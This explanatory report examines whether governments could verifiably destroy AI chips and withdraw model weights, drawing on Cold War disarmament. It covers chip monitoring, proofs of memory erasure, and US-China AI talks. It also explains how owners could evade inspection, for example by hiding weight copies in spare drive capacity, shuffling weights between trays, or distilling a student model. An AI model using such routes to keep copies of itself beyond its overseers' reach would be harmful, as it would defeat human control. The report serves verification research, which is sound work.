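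For training, the more suitable figure is the historical trend cited by Scher and colleagues, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a hidden hundredth of the chips could train models as capable as the original stock could after ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. A hidden twentieth, like the 500,000 chips in the earlier example, would take 2.7 years.

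Even this assumes that research continues at its past pace. Finding better training methods takes many experiments, which need chips, so progress should slow if countries destroy most of their stock. The hidden chips would also have only a hundredth of the original memory, which would limit the size of the models they could train. But AI has begun to speed up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers more than training efficiency, but if efficiency also improved twice as fast, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

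On either assumption, a hidden hundredth of the chips could match the original stock in less than the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing data-centre monitoring. If governments began destroying chips before that monitoring was ready, they would have to find any hidden ones through factory records, informants and intelligence.

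## Can model weights be verifiably withdrawn?

A hidden chip takes up space, draws power and has a serial number, but model weights are only a file, and every copy works as well as the original. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on some memory cards the size of a fingernail. START I covered nothing this easy to copy and hide. Russia had one missile fewer each time workers at Perm cut up an RT-23, but a government that erases one copy of a model may have others it can still use.

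Withdrawing a model could mean erasing its weights from a particular machine, proving that no copy survives anywhere, or making the surviving copies useless. Engineers have workable methods for erasing a machine and proving that they have done so, but the other two aims are much harder.

### Proving that one machine is empty

An inspector can't rely on a computer's report that it has deleted a file. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, point out that deletion software normally returns only "success" or "failure", which the user has to take on trust.

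Perito and Tsudik proposed a better method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). The inspector sends enough random data to fill the machine's entire memory, and the machine proves that it has stored the data. Random data can't be compressed, so no room is left for the old contents.

The simplest proof is for the machine to send everything back. To save time, it can instead return a digest, a short number calculated from all the data. However, a cheating machine could calculate an ordinary digest as the data arrived and throw the data away. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a keyed digest, which nobody can start calculating without a secret number called the key. They make the key the last part of the random data, so the machine must store the rest before it can start.

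The method was tested on a small wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest digest took another 28. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, about 124,000 times as much, but data-centre links are far faster than the sensor's radio. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, filling the chip's memory would take 1.6 seconds, and sending everything back would take another 1.6. If the chip instead returned a digest, computed at only 1 gigabyte a second, the whole test would take less than a minute and a half.

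The proof holds only if the inspector knows how much memory the machine has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the machine gets no outside help during the test. It also needs a small program that the owner can't change. Perito and Tsudik note that no software test can succeed against an owner who modifies the hardware. For AI servers, inspectors would have to look inside for extra memory and unplug the network cables.

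Later researchers tried to relax these conditions. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that still work if the machine has an outside accomplice, as long as communication with it is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven methods on three cheap microcontrollers and finds that none was best in every setting. One method with a formal security proof could erase all the memory, but its running time grew with the square of the memory's size, which would make it impractical for an AI chip. Another could provably erase only 1/32 of the memory.

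Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction of data. Their methods remove malicious software but aren't designed to stop a laboratory from finding traces of earlier data in the memory. With model weights, this limitation matters mainly for storage drives, because the memory beside an AI chip soon loses its contents without power.

### Scaling up to AI servers

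*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the most detailed trial on AI hardware, a set of experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. The team wanted to clear whole clusters, and a single rack can hold about 500 terabytes across its memory and drives. Sending that much random data over one 400-gigabit link would take nearly three hours, so the team used the approach of Bursuc and colleagues and had the machine generate the data itself from a short number.

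A machine that can generate the data can also cheat by discarding it and generating it again when asked. To prevent this, each entry depends on earlier entries, which depend on others before them. The inspector asks for entries at random and allows one millisecond for each reply. The processor in the test could perform about 40,900 steps in that time, and regenerating an entry took at least 65,536, so it could reply in time only if the entry was already stored.

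The extra calculation would take about 61 hours for 130 gibibytes of memory, because the machine would have to calculate more than 2,000 times as many entries as it kept. The team greatly reduced this time by dividing the memory into many smaller sections. Scaling up from measurements on Nvidia H200s, they estimated that the process would take 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200 system, which uses a later generation of Nvidia chips, excluding the drives. Including the drives could bring the total to more than 24 hours. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed so much after the first 12 gibibytes that filling it took an hour and 35 minutes.

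One millisecond is also long enough to fetch an entry from another machine, because switches in a modern data centre add only microseconds of delay. samdorey therefore requires every connected device to be wiped at the same time. Otherwise the owner could move the weights from tray to tray ahead of the test. In principle, a much stricter time limit could show whether data was in one server or its neighbour, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

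Another weakness is that drives contain more flash memory than they report, so that they can replace worn-out cells. If the reserve is 7 per cent, a tray with 15 terabytes of storage has about another terabyte that ordinary software can't reach, enough for a trillion-weight model. A state might be able to reach it by changing the drives' internal software. Cankaya lists the use of such spare capacity as an unsolved problem. To clear a machine once, it would be safer to shred the drives, fit new ones and switch the power off for a while. Proofs of erasure are more useful when the owner keeps the machines in service and inspectors want to clear them regularly.

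A related test could run between inspections. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory and asked at unpredictable moments for a calculation that used all of it. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer if the block was in the server's ordinary memory. When they also ran a model with 72 billion weights, part of the block no longer fitted on the chip, and the delay revealed this. They did not measure how often the test would miss cheating or wrongly flag an honest owner. The block also leaves 20 gigabytes free, enough for a smaller model.

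### Why nobody can prove that no copy survives

Suppose one government erases every copy of a model, and another erases every copy except one on a drive in a safe. Any test inspectors ran on the computers they know about would give the same result in both countries. With chips, inspectors can at least compare a declaration with factory records. There are no factory records for copies of a model, and making another copy uses up nothing that inspectors could count.

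Inspectors could still collect evidence that makes a hidden copy less likely or riskier to use. One rule Cankaya considers would require developers to deposit a digest of every saved version of a model with an independent body. The digest reveals nothing about the weights, but it would stop an owner from erasing a worthless file in place of the real one. Inspectors would also have to run the file before it is erased and compare its answers with those of the model in public use, in case the owner had deposited a decoy's digest.

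If an exact copy turned up later, the digest would identify it with near certainty. But changing a single weight produces a completely different digest. To detect altered copies, the independent body could keep a sealed sample of the weights themselves, since light retraining usually changes most weights only slightly.

Access logs can show who opened or copied the file, but only on systems that kept logs and from the day logging began. They would be most convincing for a model that had always been kept in one guarded building. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. If the building's outgoing connection carried only 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte would take nearly 12 days to send, and inspectors could look for such a transfer. Guards would also have to search people for memory cards. A developer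 that has already installed its model in data centres around the world can't offer this kind of evidence.

Staff may know about a copy that no log recorded, so inspectors could interview everyone who had access. But one person can copy a file, so a secret copy may have far fewer potential whistleblowers than a hidden data centre, which needs builders, technicians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might make interviews more revealing, but warn that governments could abuse it.

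A withdrawn model that is still in use might also be identifiable from its answers. In 2024 Pasquini and colleagues published LLMmap, a program that identified which of 42 versions of language models it was querying with over 95 per cent accuracy, after as few as eight questions. Governments could use something similar to check public services for a withdrawn model offered under a new name. This method would not detect a military laboratory using the model in secret, because outsiders could not see the model's answers.

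### Deletion orders and preservation promises

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models along with the data behind them. In 2021 it gave the photo-storage company Everalbum 90 days to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed from customers' pictures. In 2022 it made a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children. In 2023 it told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face-recognition models and to have other companies that had received them do the same.

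Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The Federal Trade Commission could demand records and interview employees, but the order did not require a technical inspection of the company's computers. This arrangement is reasonable for an American company, which risks heavy fines if a former employee reports a surviving copy, but a government that cheats on a treaty has no authority above it that can impose such fines.

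Some developers have promised to keep model weights, including Anthropic, which committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own. Preservation is much easier to check than deletion, because the company can produce the file and show that it matches an earlier digest. Any agreement that required deleting these weights would conflict with Anthropic's commitment.

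Taking a model out of service is little evidence that it no longer exists. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and many users complained. The company still had the model, so it could restore it for paying users within days.

### Recalling a model after release

Once a developer has published weights, or lost control of them, it no longer knows who has a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or a tool for downloading them, but the notices could not remove copies from people's own computers. That July Meta published the next version for almost anyone to download.

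In April 2024, a Microsoft team withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 shortly after release because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Microsoft had the legal right to stop distributing the model, but users had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted them elsewhere.

Both recalls were voluntary efforts by companies with limited powers. A coalition of governments could make possessing a model a crime and force the large hosting sites to remove it, and most businesses would probably comply. That would greatly reduce ordinary use, but inspectors would still have no list of the remaining copies and little prospect of compiling one for a popular model.

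### Distillation

Even if every copy of a model disappeared, much of its ability could survive in another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller, so inspectors could not trace its abilities to the teacher by comparing digests or weights.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to imitate OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They used it to produce 52,000 examples and trained a small LLaMA model on them. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the new model's answers about as often as the original's. But this overstated the new model's quality. Gudibande and colleagues found later in 2023 that models trained this way copied the original's style much better than its accuracy. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples are still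 in circulation.

Training on richer examples works better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced mainly with its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a test drawn from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which has 671 billion weights.

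The training would be easy to hide. If each example contained 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the examples would total 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass through the examples would need 6 × 32 billion weights × 4 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s at full speed could do that in about 14 hours. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not require permission for runs below 10²² operations, a threshold more than ten times higher.

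An owner that expected to lose a model could collect its answers beforehand and train a student model on them after the inspectors left. An agreement could ban student models as well as the original, much as the Federal Trade Commission's orders covered models derived from improperly obtained data. But many developers train on internet text, which now includes a lot of text written by earlier models, so investigators would have trouble deciding which models counted as students.

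### Locking the copies that remain

If nobody can find every copy, governments could try to make copies impossible to run. One way is to encrypt the weights whenever they leave the developer's data centre. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists this among the rules that secure processors attached to AI chips could enforce. Part of the necessary system already exists. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which a server receives a model's decryption key only after proving that its chips and software are in an approved state.

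The developer would withdraw such a model by refusing to release the key again, which would make stored copies useless. This could work well against ordinary customers, although researchers have broken Nvidia's protections at low cost. It works less well against the developer or its government, which may have the unencrypted weights. The key is also only a few dozen bytes long, so proving that nobody kept it is even harder than proving the same of the weights. Encryption also can't withdraw weights that are already public.

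Cankaya's system would restrict which models can run on declared chips. Devices on the network cables would record a digest of everything passing through, while the owner kept the data. Inspectors would choose random samples for the owner to submit to a sealed computer, which would repeat the calculation using an approved model. If a withdrawn model had produced the output, the results would not match. Cankaya thinks builders could assemble the system from existing parts and wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, but it is still a draft design with many open problems. If the system worked, anyone using a withdrawn model would need undeclared chips.

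### How little hardware a surviving copy needs

Controlling chips can substitute for deleting weights only if running the model takes more chips than someone can hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, which 13 H100s can supply. The draft agreement would allow 16 unmonitored H100s in one place. These are too slow for large training runs, but they could run a trillion-weight model.

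Many capable models can run on less hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both above the level at which their draft would prohibit training. R1 fits on nine H100s at one byte per weight, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single H100. In 2025 hobbyists ran a compressed version of R1 on a $10,000 Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory and no separate AI chip. It produced nearly 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

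Chip controls would still limit how widely anyone could use a withdrawn model. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses all of its trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations per token. Running at a fifth of their full speed, 16 H100s could produce about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for 32 copies of the model working at once at 50 tokens a second each. A million copies would need 500,000 H100s. Many current models use only a small part of their weights for each token and would need far fewer chips.

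Whether this is good enough depends on why governments want the model withdrawn. If they fear that it will replace millions of workers or run a vast automated research programme, limiting the chips deals with most of the danger. But one copy on a desktop computer may be enough to guide someone through making a biological weapon.

### Warhead designs survive too

Dismantling a warhead also leaves its design in existence. South Africa gave up six completed nuclear weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the government had destroyed the design information along with the hardware. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could compare the recovered uranium with production records, but they had no similar way to account for copies of the designs.

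This mattered less than it would for AI, because a government with the drawings still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, specialised plants and skilled people to build a weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of this skill had never been written down and could disappear if designers stopped practising it.

When the United States began refurbishing its W76 submarine warheads in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make a classified material called Fogbank. Officials had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the government still had the warhead's design and working examples.

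Model weights need no such reconstruction. The file already contains the result of training, so nobody needs the skill that produced it, and the software for running the model is free and widely used. Someone who found a copy of the weights on a forgotten drive ten years after a withdrawal could load them onto suitable chips and have the original model working within hours.

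## Would states agree to destroy AI hardware, and would it last?

The governments that destroyed missiles and silos in the 1990s mostly gave up weapons that were ageing, expensive to keep or more numerous than they needed. AI chips earn money for their owners, who are mostly companies, so a government would need a much stronger reason to destroy them. The silos and missiles destroyed in that period are still gone, but Russia has broken or abandoned several related promises.

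### Why governments gave up their weapons

Ukraine gave up its whole arsenal after its officials briefly considered keeping part of it. Pifer describes a day-long review soon after independence by senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which operated the ICBMs in Ukraine, and officials from the foreign and defence ministries. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years. They also depended on tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion but decays over time. Ukraine had no test site, no data from Soviet tests and no launch system of its own. Pifer estimates that a national nuclear force would have cost at least billions of dollars, when the economy was shrinking fast. The government kept the review quiet, perhaps because it would have had a weaker bargaining position if others had known the weapons were a burden.

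Age was only part of the explanation, because although the SS-19s were close to the end of their service life, the RT-23s were newer and Ukraine had built them itself. Some Ukrainians suggested keeping a few with conventional warheads. When the parliament approved START I in November 1993, it attached conditions, one of which implied that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. Ukraine began by taking warheads off the older SS-19s, and American officials had to press it to include the RT-23s. Owners of AI chips would probably also offer their oldest ones first.

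Ukraine also wanted recognition as an independent country, because Russian politicians were still claiming parts of Crimea. It insisted on joining START I as a successor to the Soviet Union rather than leaving the matter to Moscow. The United States offered a close relationship if Ukraine disarmed and implied that there would be none if it refused. At first, Washington would pay nothing until Ukraine's parliament had ratified START I, but in June 1993 it offered to start paying once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles. The Trilateral Statement promised at least $175 million for disarmament, and by March 1994 the Clinton administration planned to provide $700 million, including economic aid.

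Rough equality between the United States and Russia made the cuts easier. In 1990 each side deployed more than 2,200 long-range missiles and bombers and more than 10,000 strategic warheads. START I's ceilings cut those numbers by at least 27 and 40 per cent respectively, and neither side fell behind. Each could also choose much of what it gave up. The United States retired its Minuteman IIs, which dated from the 1960s. Russia had to account for the destruction of 154 SS-18 silos, but 104 of these were in Kazakhstan, so only 50 had to be destroyed in Russia.

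Russia and Ukraine could hardly afford to destroy their weapons, so American money removed a practical obstacle. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* counts 2,531 missiles destroyed across the former Soviet Union, and more than 1,300 silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers taken out of service. Many of those weapons had been aimed at the United States, so the American public also benefited from the spending.

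### The promises to Ukraine

Ukraine asked for a treaty that would guarantee its security. American officials refused because they did not want a legal commitment that would need Senate approval. They offered "assurances" instead of "guarantees", which suggested the kind of protection the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so, according to Pifer, American diplomats read a statement into the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" throughout.

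The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They had already made most of these promises in earlier international agreements. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about the commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine.

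Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris. The Russian minister was also in the city but did not attend. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing.

Pifer wrote in 2011 that nuclear weapons would have done little for Ukraine's security, partly because few people saw a risk of a major war with Russia. That risk turned out to be real, but his other reasons still hold. Many of the missiles and warheads would have reached the end of their service life by the late 1990s, and keeping them could have left Ukraine isolated. Still, after what happened to Ukraine, a government asked to give up its AI chips in exchange for promises would have good reason to be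 wary. It would be wiser for that government to ask for something it could receive in stages, as Ukraine did when it exchanged warheads for reactor fuel.

### What stayed destroyed

Nobody has rebuilt the silos at Pervomaisk or returned an RT-23 to service. Russia also finished selling the United States uranium taken from weapons. The last delivery arrived in December 2013, three months before Russia annexed Crimea.

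The two countries were much slower with plutonium. In 2000 each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Both were supposed to use it in reactors, but the United States later decided to dilute its share and bury it because this was cheaper. Russia objected that someone could recover the diluted plutonium, and it suspended the agreement in 2016. On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025). Neither country had disposed of its 34 tonnes by then.

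The weapons that Ukraine had "eliminated" by transferring them to Russia also survived. In 2022 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was firing some of the transferred cruise missiles, without their nuclear warheads, at Ukraine.

Destroying the old missiles did not stop Russia from building new ones. START II's ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs never took effect, and after START I expired in December 2009, Russia began deploying a new multiple-warhead ICBM, the Yars.

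New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the two governments did so in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its expiry did not bring back any destroyed silos, but it left both countries free to put stored warheads back on missiles with room for more, which would be much quicker than building new missiles.

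### How quickly could a state rebuild?

Silos can be replaced fairly quickly. China began building three large missile fields in about 2020, and the US Department of Defense judged that it had probably finished at least 300 silos there in 2022. Missiles usually take longer, especially if the old production line is gone. The United States awarded the main contract for the Sentinel, its replacement for the Minuteman III, in September 2020 and does not expect to deploy it until the 2030s. A country that lost both its silos and the ability to make missiles might therefore need a decade or more to replace them, and satellites would probably reveal the construction years before it was complete.

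Factories could replace destroyed chips much sooner. If governments destroyed the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents but left the factories running at about 9 million a quarter, replacing them would take about 13 months (40 ÷ 9 = 4.4 quarters). If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, replacement would take less than nine months. At the rate in the lower forecast from the Institute for Progress, about 17 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would take about two years and four months.

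China would need longer to replace its chips without imports. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the world bought about 13 million that year. Huawei's supply chain produced about 6 per cent of these, which is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the share refers to computing power. At that rate, China would need two and a half years to replace its stock. Chinese output has probably risen since, but China would still recover more slowly than a country that could buy from Nvidia.

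Scher and colleagues expect rebuilding to take a decade or more, but only if governments also dismantle the factories. A country might need about that long to replace a missile force.

### Who would pay for the chips?

Destroying AI hardware could be very expensive. At the mid-2025 price of $31,000 for an H100, 40 million H100-equivalents would be worth $1.24 trillion. Newer chips provide the same computing power for less money and used chips lose value, but even at a quarter of that price the total would be $310 billion. By comparison, the United States spent $630 million over about ten years to eliminate Ukraine's missiles, bombers and bases. Governments would probably also have to compensate their own companies for lost income, which Ukraine's silos did not generate.

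A rich government could also pay a rival to destroy its chips, as the United States paid for missile destruction in the 1990s. But compensating China for its 2 million H100-equivalents would cost $62 billion at the 2025 price. Perhaps a third of them were smuggled, so Congress would be paying for some chips that the United States had tried to keep out of China.

Washington could instead offer chips, which China wants more than cash. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser American controls on chip exports were among Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit. Giving China new chips for destroying old ones would make little sense if the aim were to reduce computing power. The exchange could work if the new chips went to monitored data centres, or if China instead received guaranteed computing time at a centre in a third country. But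 after the Budapest Memorandum, China would want to know what would happen if the United States cut off its access.

Governments could lower the cost by waiting for chips to age. A chip from 2022 is already worth much less than it was when new, so its owner might accept a modest payment. But a chip that has lost that much value usually adds little to the country's computing power, so destroying it would achieve little.

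### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit or inspect chips. Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote before their meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always stay under human control. Earlier that week, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was proposing that the United States and China notify each other about AI incidents affecting national security.

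Bessent's idea became part of the official outcome. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published a similar commitment. None of the eight items on Xinhua's list limits chips or provides for inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

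The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. The new American licensing rule on remote access to AI chips took effect the same day.

After returning home, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported in November that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Inspectors would find such a promise very hard to check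 anyway, because an officer might approve every AI recommendation without really considering it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to proposing inspections when he addressed the UN Security Council in September. He suggested that governments start with a narrow agreement, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. That would help prepare for an agreement on chips, but Amodei can't commit the United States to it.

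China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including at industrial plants, but has refused to join American and Russian negotiations on nuclear reductions. In 2020 a senior Chinese diplomat said that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. China might make the same argument about destroying AI chips.

### Could rivals agree?

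A common danger could persuade states to agree. The two presidents already say they want to keep AI under control, and a serious accident might make them willing to make much greater sacrifices for safety. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. If a leading company can slow down voluntarily, governments may have more freedom than people usually assume when they call the AI race unstoppable.

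But a company that has paused can resume whenever it likes, whereas it would have to replace chips it had destroyed. The American and Chinese governments may also fear different things. An agreement that slows the United States will not reassure an American president who worries mainly about China getting ahead. Chinese leaders may suspect the United States of using safety to preserve its lead. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

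Because so few companies make AI chips, governments could make cuts last by stopping production. But that would end China's attempt to become independent of foreign factories, while the United States would still have close relations with Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China would probably demand a say over the foreign factories, and those three governments would have to agree.

Equal cuts could leave the two sides very unequal, even though they sound fair. Suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 2 million. If each destroys half, the first keeps a lead of five to one. If both come down to 1 million, the first must destroy nine-tenths of its chips and the second only half. States have agreed to unequal cuts before. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but both ended up with none of the missiles it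 covered and kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

Commercial ownership of AI hardware is a serious obstacle, though governments have overcome this kind of obstacle before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into private factories because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also help to make weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international verification in 2017. The following year, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Russia. Inspectors had verified the destruction of the declared stock but could not rule out a hidden one.

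Companies and governments would also worry that inspections could expose secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose confidential business information. Inspectors could watch chips being crushed without learning much, but to make sure that no chips were missing, they would have to visit working data centres and examine records of customers and purchases. Governments might let inspectors watch the crushing but refuse these wider checks.

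The AI race is the hardest problem. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they negotiated START I, after decades of trying to outbuild each other. But by 1990 each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, and another thousand would have added little to its security. Another thousand AI chips can still bring in revenue or speed up research, and a country that thinks it is close to a decisive lead has a strong reason to keep all its chips.

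That could change if new chips stopped bringing large gains, or if both governments came to fear the next generation of AI more than they feared each other. Until then, they are more likely to accept measures that leave their chips running, such as the incident channel they agreed on in September.
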